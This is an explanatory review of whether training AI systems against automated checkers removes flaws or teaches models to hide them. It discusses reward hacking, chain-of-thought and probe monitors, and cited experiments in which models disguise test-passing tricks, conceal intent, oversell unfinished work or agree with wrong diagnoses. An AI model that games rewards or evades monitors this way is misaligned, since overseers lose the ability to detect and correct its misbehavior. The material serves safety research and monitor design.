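# Does optimizing against a limited automated checker remove flaws or hide them from it?

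## Why a clean result from a checker can mean two things

A checker is any automated procedure that looks for flaws in a candidate, such as a program, an image classifier, a system that plays Go or a single answer from a language model. Checkers include test suites, attack programs that search for inputs on which a classifier fails, monitors that scan a model's output for signs of misconduct, and lie detectors. An engineer can use a checker only for inspection and leave the system unchanged, or build it into the process that improves the system, so that training or filtering acts on whatever the checker catches.

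*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker error, reports that most open reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program scores a language model's answers, and training favors the answers that score well. Software researchers have used a similar approach for more than a decade in automated program repair, where a tool proposes patches for a bug and keeps one that passes the tests.

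Every limited checker misses something, so a clean report after optimizing against one has two possible explanations. The first is removal, where the flaw has become rarer by a measure that doesn't depend on the checker used in the optimization. The second is evasion, where the flaw is still there but the checker has stopped reporting it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines whether training a language model with a lie detector makes it more honest or teaches it to fool the detector while it continues to deceive.

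### The loop

A process produces one or more candidates, and the checker returns a verdict or score for each. An optimizer uses the results to change or replace the candidates, and the cycle repeats until the verdicts look good or the budget runs out. A checker whose results change the candidates, through training or selection, is an in-loop checker.

How the optimizer makes its changes depends on the kind of feedback it gets from the checker. A neural network's behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. If the score varies smoothly with the weights, the optimizer can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the weights improves the score fastest. Training moves the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process many thousands of times. Adversarial training uses gradients in this way. An attack program chooses inputs that make the model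 fail, and training adjusts the model to get them right. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the attack as generating examples repeatedly during training, each with its correct label.

Many checkers of text and code give no gradient. They show whether a program passes its tests, but not which of the model's weights to change. Reinforcement learning can train the model without a gradient from the checker. The model writes several answers to one question, the checker scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the push on each answer equals its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the checker accepts one answer in four, so that the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted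 answer gets a push of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The accepted answer gets the same push even if it is wrong, which is why Gupta and Joshi write that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. So learning stops when a checker passes every answer, even if flaws remain. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where they trained a language model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. One of their checkers tested only whether the explanation named the right decision. It almost always did, and 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The checker's score stayed at a perfect 1.000, while the true quality of the explanations barely changed, going from 0.731 to 0.714.

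Best-of-N sampling selects an answer without changing the model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also generates and scores answers, but then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones, so it combines selection with training.

Developers often restrain the optimizer, usually with a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving its outputs away from those of a reference model, typically the version from an earlier stage of training. Training then maximizes R − βD, where R is the score, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the new model often produces text that the reference model would almost never write. According to Lambert,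 too much optimization can lead to repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies reward hacking by a rise in average reward while performance on the intended task declines. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

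### How a checker falls short

A bounded checker is one that misses some flaws. It may cover few cases, search weakly or misjudge what it inspects.

A program that passes its tests may be correct, or it may have bugs the tests don't catch. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. He allowed an exception, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls, for functions with a finite set of inputs, since trying all of them proves the function correct. This is rarely possible for real programs. Researchers in program repair therefore call a patch that passes the original tests "plausible", and *ComPass* (2026) divides plausible patches into correct ones, which match the developer's intended fix, and overfitting ones, which do not. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021)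 found that only 13.8% to 41.6% of patches from four repair tools passed every test in an independent suite. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) explains that patches overfit because the tests guiding the repair are incomplete.

Weak search is a different failing, in which the checker could find a flaw but doesn't search thoroughly enough. An attack program that tests an image classifier can fail this way. It looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs modified so that the model misclassifies them, and it usually follows the model's gradients to find them. Gradient masking occurs when those gradients stop guiding the attack toward bad inputs that still exist, so a simple attack finds nothing. Researchers test for this with an adaptive attack, which they design or tune against the particular defense. NIST cites one study that got past ten methods for detecting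 adversarial examples and another that used adaptive attacks to defeat thirteen published defenses.

Then there is plain misjudgment. A spell-checker goes over every word of a letter and still passes "form" where the writer meant "from". Answer checkers in mathematics make mistakes of this sort in both directions. Some reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Language models acting as judges lean the other way, and some have approved a response consisting of a single punctuation mark. Wrongly rejecting good work is a false alarm. Accepting bad work is a miss, and misses are what make a clean report ambiguous. (The literature on answer checking calls an accepted wrong answer a "false positive",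 because there the positive verdict is "correct".)

Some checkers examine how a language model produces its answer. One kind reads the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that the model writes first. Another kind is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from the model's internal activations. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiments was a probe of the simplest type, a logistic regression on activations from the model's middle layer. It was accurate but relied partly on the syntax of the response, which shows that a probe can respond to features that correlate with lying rather than to lying itself.

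A test suite can combine these failings by covering few cases and judging some of them wrongly. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, tests that language models had written to repair faulty suites were themselves defective 61.9% of the time.

### One thousand outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are flawed. The in-loop checker has a recall (also called true positive rate) of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the flawed outputs. It therefore catches 240 and misses 60. For simplicity, assume it never flags a sound output.

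A developer who knows that the checker's recall is 80% can divide its 240 flags by 0.8 to get 300 flaws, the correct number. After the optimizer runs for a while, the system produces 1,000 new outputs and the checker flags none. The same calculation now gives zero flaws. That inference would be sound if recall were still 80% and each flaw were detected independently. Even if there were only three flaws, the probability of missing all of them would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

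But the optimizer has changed which flaws are present. Even filtering does this. If the developer discards the 240 flagged outputs from the first batch and reruns the checker on the other 760, the checker will flag none of them, though 60 are flawed. Its recall on those 60 is zero because the filter kept only flaws that the checker misses.

So the clean report on the new batch fits at least three outcomes. There may be no flaws left, because whatever fixed the 240 flaws the checker could detect also fixed the 60 it couldn't. There may be 60 left, because the optimizer fixed only what the checker caught, in which case the system has improved a great deal but still has its original blind spot. Or all 300 may remain, with the 240 now in a form the checker doesn't report. Any number in between is also possible.

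| Flaws left in 1,000 outputs | In-loop checker's flags | True flaw rate | In-loop recall on remaining flaws | Flags from a held-out checker with 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 6% | 0% | about 30 |
| 300 | 0 | 30% | 0% | about 150 |

The true flaw rate separates all three, but it is the hardest to get. Measuring it requires people who can recognize the flaw, or a task with an exact answer. People can check a random sample rather than every output. If 6% of outputs are flawed, carefully reading 50 has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one flaw, though distinguishing 6% from 3% takes a much larger sample. Arunkumar and colleagues chose their access-control task because a computer could work out the true score of every explanation. When they trained a model against one imperfect checker, which could not detect irrelevant reasons, the checker's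 score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Without the exact score, a developer would have seen only the 0.940 and had good reason to think the training had worked. When they trained the same model on the exact score instead, the true score rose to an average of 0.871.

Recall on the remaining flaws shows whether a clean result is informative. It is zero whether 60 flaws remain or 300, so it can't distinguish those cases, but it does show that the earlier 80% no longer holds. Recall has to be measured on flawed outputs from the current system, because the checker hasn't changed and would catch the same 240 flaws in the original batch in all three cases. Gupta and Joshi accordingly recommend that researchers measure a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and end of training, and record a trusted score alongside the training score throughout.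 They cite one checker, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, though none of those models had been trained against it.

The practical substitute for ground truth is a held-out checker, which is used only to evaluate the candidate and has had no influence on it. It doesn't have to be especially good. The one in the table catches only half of the flaws, but its counts of 0, 30 and 150 are still easy to tell apart. False alarms make the counts somewhat harder to interpret. If the checker also flagged 2% of sound outputs, the counts would be about 20, 49 and 164, and the developer would need to know that a flawless batch gets about 20 flags.

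*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this test with a panel of stronger models that took no part in training. When the training checker was weak, agreeing with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. When the training checker was stronger, with 92% agreement, the two scores rose closely together. A developer watching only the training score would have seen a rise in both runs.

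A held-out checker must have different blind spots from the in-loop checker. Suppose the 150 flaws it could catch in the original batch were all among the 240 that the in-loop checker caught. Then it would flag none of the 60 survivors, and two clean reports would be no better evidence than one. Language models used as judges often overlap in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

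A checker can also return a clean report when it is still able to detect the flaw. Many checkers produce a suspicion score and raise a flag only above some threshold. The LessWrong post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes cases in which a monitor could still separate bad behavior from good, but gave the bad behavior lower suspicion scores than before. In such cases, bad behavior can fall below the threshold and still score higher than good behavior, so a developer who looks at the raw scores may be able to find it.

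Whether a checker is held-out depends on how people use it. If a developer trains five versions of a model, runs the held-out checker on each and ships the one with the fewest flags, they have used its results to select a model, so it becomes an in-loop checker like the other.

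## The case that optimization hides flaws

Some writers on AI safety think a clean report after optimization should worry a developer. In the example of 1,000 outputs, they would expect 60 or even 300 flaws to remain, and would be surprised by zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. One item concerns a detector of "unaligned" thoughts, which serve something other than what the developers want. Training against such a detector, he wrote, partly optimizes for better thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

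In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explained the mechanism with a story about a software executive who, tired of errors, pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard. Developers can earn the money by fixing bugs, but writing code that fails silently also earns it and takes less work. Soon the dashboard looks excellent, but customers have as much trouble as before, and later they have more because nobody sees the new problems. Wentworth adds that no developer has to intend this, since code that fails silently will spread if it earns bonuses.

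The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The checker has blind spots.
2. The flaw still earns reward, or at least costs nothing to keep.
3. The optimizer can reach the blind spots.
4. Therefore, pressure from the checker moves flaws into its blind spots.

### Blind spots with a pattern

The argument that optimization hides flaws works only if the checker's misses follow a pattern. If a monitor overlooks one cheating answer in five at random, no style of cheating is safer than any other. Training then penalizes cheating in general, because there is no style that reliably escapes detection for it to favor.

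Yudkowsky thinks that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would also learn where they go wrong, and could score highest by producing outputs that they overrate. Wentworth has the same worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training favors whatever they rate highly, usually through a second model that predicts the ratings. He cites a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to stay in front of it, so that a person watching thought it had succeeded. Wentworth stresses that the system doesn't have to be clever for this to happen, because selecting for high ratings will find the raters' systematic oversights.

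Updating the checker to fix its blind spots during training may make matters worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, limited his warning to "static" monitors, which stay the same throughout training. But in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, discusses a probe that developers retrain every 100 steps. He suspects that this would produce a model whose internal activations no simple probe can read. He thinks that if developers trained against a frozen probe instead, they could probably fit a new one that works. Nanda presents both as guesses that need testing.

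### Flaws that still pay

A coding model asked to repair a function can earn the same reward by fixing it properly or by finding a trick that passes the tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), compares this to paying people for rat tails, which leads them to breed rats. A monitor removes the reward only for the tricks it flags, so the tricks it misses still earn the reward.

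This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the model can solve 40% of its tasks honestly, while a trick always passes the tests. An answer earns 1 if it passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag it, and otherwise 0. The monitor flags 80% of open tricks and 5% of disguised ones, and never flags honest work.

| Strategy | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
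| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Open trick | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Disguised trick | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With the monitor in place, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, so training at first makes the model more honest. Disguised cheating still earns the most reward, and if the model finds a way to do it, training will favor it. Mowshowitz describes a model that first gets caught, then stops cheating, and after much more training learns to fool the monitor, which is a harder strategy to find. He was commenting on an experiment by OpenAI. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing the model's "bad thoughts" led it to hide its intent.

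*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long review of this dispute, quotes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's view that developers can safely reward either a model's chain of thought (CoT) or its results, but shouldn't mix the two. If they reward only results, the model will cheat, but its chain of thought will usually show the cheating. If they only train it to imitate a teacher's reasoning, it gains nothing by cheating, though Kokotajlo expects it to perform worse. Rewarding both encourages the model to cheat and to hide the cheating in its chain of thought.

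Other flaws, such as a bug that no test covers, don't raise the checker's score, but they survive because removing them wouldn't raise it either. This weaker form of the argument predicts the 60 leftover flaws in the earlier example, but not all 300.

### Getting to the blind spot

Reinforcement learning strengthens only answers that the model writes, so a disguised trick that would score 0.95 has no effect on training until the model writes it. If the model would do so once in a million answers, a run of 80,000 answers has about an 8% chance of containing the trick. A run of ten million would almost certainly contain several instances, and training would make the trick more likely to recur, so a monitor that works in a short run can fail in a longer one.

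Nanda distinguishes between two ways of training against a probe. If the probe's score is added to the reward, the model has to find what lowers the score by trial and error. If training computes gradients through the probe, they show directly how to change the activations to lower the score, which can shorten the search. Nanda is more worried about the gradient version, while a commenter on his post guessed the reverse, and neither offered an experiment. The commenter's reasoning was that gradients may defeat only the one probe, whereas a disguise found by trial and error may work against many.

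Yudkowsky expects systems to reach the checker's blind spots more easily as they improve, since a powerful AI searches options that its overseers never consider. A system that understands its situation could also choose its visible behavior to mislead them. This part of his case is about machines much more capable than those of 2022, so experiments on weaker models can support it only indirectly.

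Training might be designed to keep the optimizer away from the checker's blind spots. The researcher Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without ruining itself. People feel rewarded or distressed by what they believe about a distant friend, so the brain's reward system must be reading beliefs. He argues that these rewards change only what people want, while what they see and hear shapes their beliefs, so the rewards can't train the beliefs to look good. Nobody has shown how to separate a language model's beliefs from its desires in this way.

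Each step of the argument calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Step | Evidence that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker has patterned blind spots | People label a sample of flawed outputs and compare those the checker caught with those it missed | The misses look random |
| The flaw pays, or costs nothing | Researchers compare the rewards of flawed and sound outputs, leaving out the checker's penalty | Flawed outputs earn clearly less |
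| The optimizer can reach the blind spots | Researchers train for longer, or with a looser KL penalty, and look for flawed outputs that pass | Such outputs hardly ever appear |
| Flaws move into the blind spots | Researchers apply a held-out checker before and after training | Its flags fall to the level of a flawless batch |

### Losing the measuring instrument

Mowshowitz also claims that training on a checker ruins it as a measuring instrument. His rule is to train only on a model's output, and never on the method that produced it or the technique people use to study that method, because that technique is how people find out that the model is misbehaving.

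Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's clean reports uninformative even if the training did remove the flaw. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-half chance that a model cheats. A monitor that played no part in training flags four out of five cheating models and no honest ones, so a clean report cuts the probability of cheating from one half to one sixth. Now suppose the developer had instead trained the model until the monitor stopped flagging it. The model would get a clean report whether it had learned to be honest or learned to hide its cheating, so the report would no longer help to tell which had happened. The training may well have made honesty more likely, but the developer would need other evidence to know.

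For Wentworth, this loss is the main danger. Engineers usually succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which they can't do when problems are hidden. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment method he knows of that makes problems less visible. One objection is that companies reward their staff for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that large organizations do hide problems, often until a disaster exposes them, and that people have survived because twentieth-century technology could hardly have wiped them out. This is a fair answer about the stakes, but he also concedes, in effect, that organizations do a great deal of useful work while some of their problems stay hidden.

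Developers can make a checker less reliable by accidentally training against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that accidentally training on properties a company meant to hold out can leave it "radically misled" by its own evaluations. Accidental training doesn't necessarily have this effect, though. OpenAI also graded chains of thought by accident in some training runs, and presented evidence that this had not harmed its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

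### A test that nobody trains on

Kokotajlo wants developers to leave the chain of thought alone so that it can serve as such an instrument. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes a "golden era" in which people can more or less tell what AIs are thinking, and asks companies not to end it by training the reasoning "to look nice". Researchers could then study how a model's training and written principles affect the way it really thinks. A comment under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes the more general demand that developers keep "SOME held-out test set" and avoid training on anything even remotely similar to it. The commenter sees no deep reason to allow training on behavior but not on the chain of thought, but considers the chain of thought the best candidate for the test set.

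In a comment on Nanda's post, the researcher Bronson Schoen gives a reason for putting the line there. Internal activations produce the chain of thought, which leads to the behavior. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the reasoning and the internals, but one who trains on the internals has no earlier stage to check. If the bad behavior then disappears, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become harder to interpret.

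Schoen also objects that companies assume a training method causes no concealment until someone proves that it does, which he calls an "inverted burden of proof". His example is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models on reasoning about written safety rules. He says OpenAI adopted it without showing that it avoids concealment. He thinks people who train against a detector should produce a second one that they have good reason to think the training hasn't compromised.

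Nanda answered that "held-out detector" covers many different things. Training might break simple probes but leave more complex ones working, or make one concept harder to detect without affecting others, and he doesn't want untested assumptions to rule out a promising field. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't really answer Schoen's point about deployment, because a developer who wrongly assumes that a method is safe will see a clean report and have no reason to look again.

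### How far the objection reaches

Mowshowitz permits training on final outputs but is strict about everything else. He counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or a later one as optimizing against the monitor. Even repairing the training tasks in which a monitor caught cheating might favor the kinds of cheating it can't catch. OpenAI acknowledged this risk but reported no evidence of it so far.

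Wentworth also objects to training on outputs, because people who judge outputs have blind spots too. The robot hand fooled someone who was watching its behavior directly. Wentworth would rather understand a network well enough to write the right goal into it, which nobody yet knows how to do. His position is more consistent than Mowshowitz's here, because the premises apply to any checker whose misses follow a pattern, whatever it inspects. Mowshowitz's exception for outputs therefore needs a separate justification, which Schoen's ordering supplies. Training on outputs may hide some flaws from whoever judges the outputs, but it leaves better tools for inspecting the steps that produce them.

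Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks it is probably better not to train against the chain of thought, but warns that this is not a complete solution, because a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of the text.

### What the argument leaves open

The premises show that evading the checker is possible and can be rewarded, but not that training will favor it over a real fix. In the invented example, disguised tricks win because the model can solve only 40% of its tasks honestly. If it could solve 97%, honest work would earn more than the 0.95 available from a disguised trick, and training against the same monitor, with the same blind spot, would push the model toward honesty. Training could also favor a modest improvement in skill over a disguise that is very rare or hard to learn. We would have to measure real systems to know how often each outcome occurs.

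A commenter on Wentworth's essay pressed this objection, arguing that Wentworth divides the future into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails, although RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If there is a continuum, a method that does both could still help a project succeed, provided that developers don't overuse it. Wentworth answered that companies will train away the easily noticed problems anyway, for commercial reasons, so safety researchers add nothing by working on RLHF. He also put the probability that trial and error fails for human-level AI close to 1. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth had supported this with long quotations from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who considers the effect far less important.

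## The case that optimization can remove flaws

People who expect training against a checker to remove flaws mostly accept that checkers have blind spots, but they doubt that the flaws will end up in them. In the example of 1,000 outputs, they think a clean report can mean that almost no flaws remain, either because the checker misses very little or because fixing the flaws was easier than hiding them.

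### A checker that comes close to the worst case

One version of this argument comes from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied it to image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They specified what an attacker may do, such as changing each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, and then trained the classifier on images altered in the most harmful way within that limit. If the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong it is) stays small even on those images, no permitted attack can fool it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

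In practice, the exact worst case can't be found, so the checker used during training is an attack program that searches for a very bad case. The closer the program gets to the worst case, the more a clean result means. As a hypothetical example, suppose the program always finds a change at least 90% as harmful as the worst one. If the most harmful change it finds after training scores 0.09, the worst one scores at most 0.10, so the program can't have missed anything serious.

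The 90% figure also has to hold for the trained classifier, since training might have made its flaws harder to find. Mądry and colleagues started their attack, which follows the classifier's gradients, from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The losses it reached were close together, both on ordinary classifiers and on ones trained against the attack. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledge that isolated inputs with much higher loss could exist. All 100,000 runs used the same method, so they are weaker evidence about other methods.

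Every error an attack program finds is also real, because the researchers know the image's correct label, whereas a probe used to detect lies can be wrong about whether a model is lying. Steven Byrnes, who sides with the critics on language models, makes an exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* for interpretability so good that "problematic thoughts have nowhere to hide", but he calls this a long shot. So the case for removal in language models needs an argument that works even with a checker the model could fool.

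### The path of least resistance

Neel Nanda makes this case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He writes that gradient descent generally takes "the path of least resistance". If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the checker, the checker needs to be very robust. But if the model could also do well by behaving as its developers want, the checker only has to be harder to defeat than the good behavior is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

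The numbers below are invented. Each cost stands for the amount of training a model needs before it does well by that route.

| Situation | Cost of honest work | Cost of fooling the checker | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | 30 | 10 | Fooling the checker |
| Better checker | 30 | 50 | Honest work |
| Better checker, harder tasks | 80 | 50 | Fooling the checker |
| Excellent checker, impossible tasks | No honest solution | 500 | Fooling the checker |

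A model could fool the better checker, but on the original tasks it learns to do the work honestly before it learns to cheat. Developers can bring this about by improving the checker or making honest work easier. The comparison assumes that honest work, once learned, earns about as much reward as cheating, which was not true in the previous section's example.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the expected rewards of cheating and honest attempts. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. An answer earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed the tests. They simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, which matches the calculation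 if the penalty for being caught cancels the 3.0 (0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5). An honest attempt had an expected reward of about 1.25, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems.

Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had scored at least as high before training. The real monitors' errors had patterns that the model learned to exploit, and most runs against them ended with the model cheating. This supports Nanda's arithmetic, but also the critics' premise that patterned blind spots are the dangerous ones.

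Wong and colleagues also tried using problems that were easier to solve honestly. On a hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of runs did, and the cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating rather than just delayed it.

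The behavior with the highest reward isn't always the easiest to learn. In another of their tasks, the model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis received half the reward of giving the right answer, yet the model learned to agree. Presumably agreeing was easier to learn than medicine. A developer therefore can't tell what a model will learn just by comparing the rewards.

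Nanda's argument also suggests another reading of OpenAI's experiment, in which penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" led it to hide its intent. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a comment by Josh Levy that OpenAI's monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. The model could keep cheating as long as its reasoning didn't mention it. Levy argues that if the monitor had seen both, the model might have found it easier to work honestly than to hide its cheating in both. OpenAI left out the actions to isolate the effect on the chain of thought, so its experiment can't show whether Levy is right.

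Nanda borrows the phrase "not fighting backprop" from Goodfire, a company that develops training methods based on interpretability and so has a stake in this dispute. Backprop, or backpropagation, is the procedure that computes the gradients. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns mathematics from solutions written in pirate slang. If developers try to block the part of each update that teaches the slang, the model finds another way to produce it, because it is still being trained to match those solutions. Goodfire says it has other methods that have not yet failed in this way.

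### Every training signal is a stand-in

Nanda also accuses the critics of an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning they hold one method to a standard they don't apply to others. Developers can't train on good behavior itself, only on a proxy for it, such as a person's rating or another model's judgment. By convention, they may do this with a model's behavior but not with its chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals. He adds that some things developers want may be easiest to specify using internals, such as good behavior that doesn't depend on the model knowing someone is watching.

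*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* extends the point to most of the leading alignment methods. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model revises its answers to fit written principles, and a second model then scores new answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even training on examples of good answers relies on someone's opinion of what a good answer is. The author thinks current models behave well in most contexts, and takes this as a sign that training on proxies for good behavior has worked so far. The author grants that models still cheat on some tasks and oversell unfinished work. Critics could reply that they would expect overselling, because a hurried judge is likely to miss it.

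If blind spots were enough to rule out a checker, developers would have to give up nearly all training. Wentworth more or less accepts this, since he also objects to training on outputs, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to him. Other critics need a further reason to reject a particular checker, such as Schoen's point about keeping an earlier stage to inspect. Nanda himself concedes that although outputs and chains of thought both look like model outputs at first glance, "it turns out there's a big difference".

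### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones. A frozen probe detects one pattern in the activations, so a model can escape it just by representing deception differently. Training against each new probe rules out one pattern after another, and the training pressure then falls on what Nanda calls "the property of being probeable". He also thinks that retraining would probably make the method more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it.

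A commenter asked why the second round should be riskier than the first, since a model that has already moved from one readable pattern to another might do so again. Nanda answered that the pressure builds up over many rounds, but neither of them had experimental evidence.

Developers can also freeze the model that the probe reads. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write practice tasks this way. A frozen copy of the original model reads each task, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's own activations don't affect the score, so the model can raise it only by changing what it writes. It might still write text that misleads the probe.

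*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used a frozen copy of a language model with 12 billion parameters to reduce the model's false claims. One set of probes marked doubtful claims, and another, reading the frozen copy, rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. After 360 training steps, the model's own answers contained 10% fewer false claims. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so this reduction didn't come from saying less. The reduction was 58% when the probes ran as the model wrote and the best of 32 attempted corrections was inserted.

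The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behavior was easier for the model than evading the probe, though they acknowledge that more training might change this. One weakness in their evidence is that the same larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels for the probes and counted the false claims. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes could have learned the same mistake and the evaluation would not have caught it.

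### Several checkers, and alternatives to a penalty

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also proposes training against several checkers that fail in different ways, while keeping others for evaluation. In the example of 1,000 outputs, two checkers that each miss 60 of the 300 flaws would both miss about 12 if their misses were unrelated, but all 60 if they had the same blind spot. The post cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden flaws in code. When a monitor checked only its code or only its reasoning, the model used its reasoning to get flaws through. When monitors checked both, reasoning no longer helped it succeed without setting off an alarm.

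Checkers from different developers can still share blind spots. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other companies, which had no part in the training, fell by 30% to 34%.

The post's author finds it plausible that, with enough variety, developers could train against every checker they have. A commenter objected that only a held-out measure can show whether training has produced good behavior rather than hidden misbehavior. The author replied that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children to behave well just to keep a way of testing them, but admitted that this wasn't a clean argument. The commenter's argument is stronger. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes a middle position, arguing that training on the chain of thought may be a good tradeoff if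 other reliable ways of monitoring remain, and that the real problem is training on all of them.

Goodfire suggests using interpretability tools that need little compute during training and reserving slow, thorough ones for a test before release. It concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the test could be of the tools used in training.

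The result also depends on how developers respond when a monitor detects misbehavior. Penalizing the flagged answer makes it less likely but doesn't determine what replaces it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes having a language model describe the misbehavior at several levels of generality, then teaching the model a principle drawn from that description. For example, if a monitor caught a model inventing a test result, developers could train the model to reason about honest reporting in general, including in cases the monitor would miss. The author thinks this is less likely than a penalty to produce hidden misbehavior, but offers no experiment comparing the two.

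Wong and colleagues also tested dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. Penalties had shifted the model's activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Dropping the answers prevented this shift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With language-model judges, dropping answers brought no benefit. Heavy penalties also made training collapse in some cases, and 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and rose with the monitor's score.

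### How much there is to lose

Critics want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can be used to test models. Nanda hopes it will become good enough for that, but doesn't think it is yet. He knows of no lie detector he trusts, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model reports experimental. If he is right, training against a probe loses less than the critics fear. But the same unreliability may also make the probe unsuitable for training.

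Nanda doesn't know whether using these methods on developers' most advanced models would do more good than harm. He argues for finding out, and doesn't claim that developers should already use them on those models. He guesses that using a model's internals to improve its coding style does little damage to later audits, but he worries more about using them to make a model safe.

### What would have to be true

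The case for removal depends on several conditions, each of which researchers can test:

1. **Good behavior is within the model's reach.** If researchers make the tasks easier and leave the checker alone, the true flaw rate should fall.
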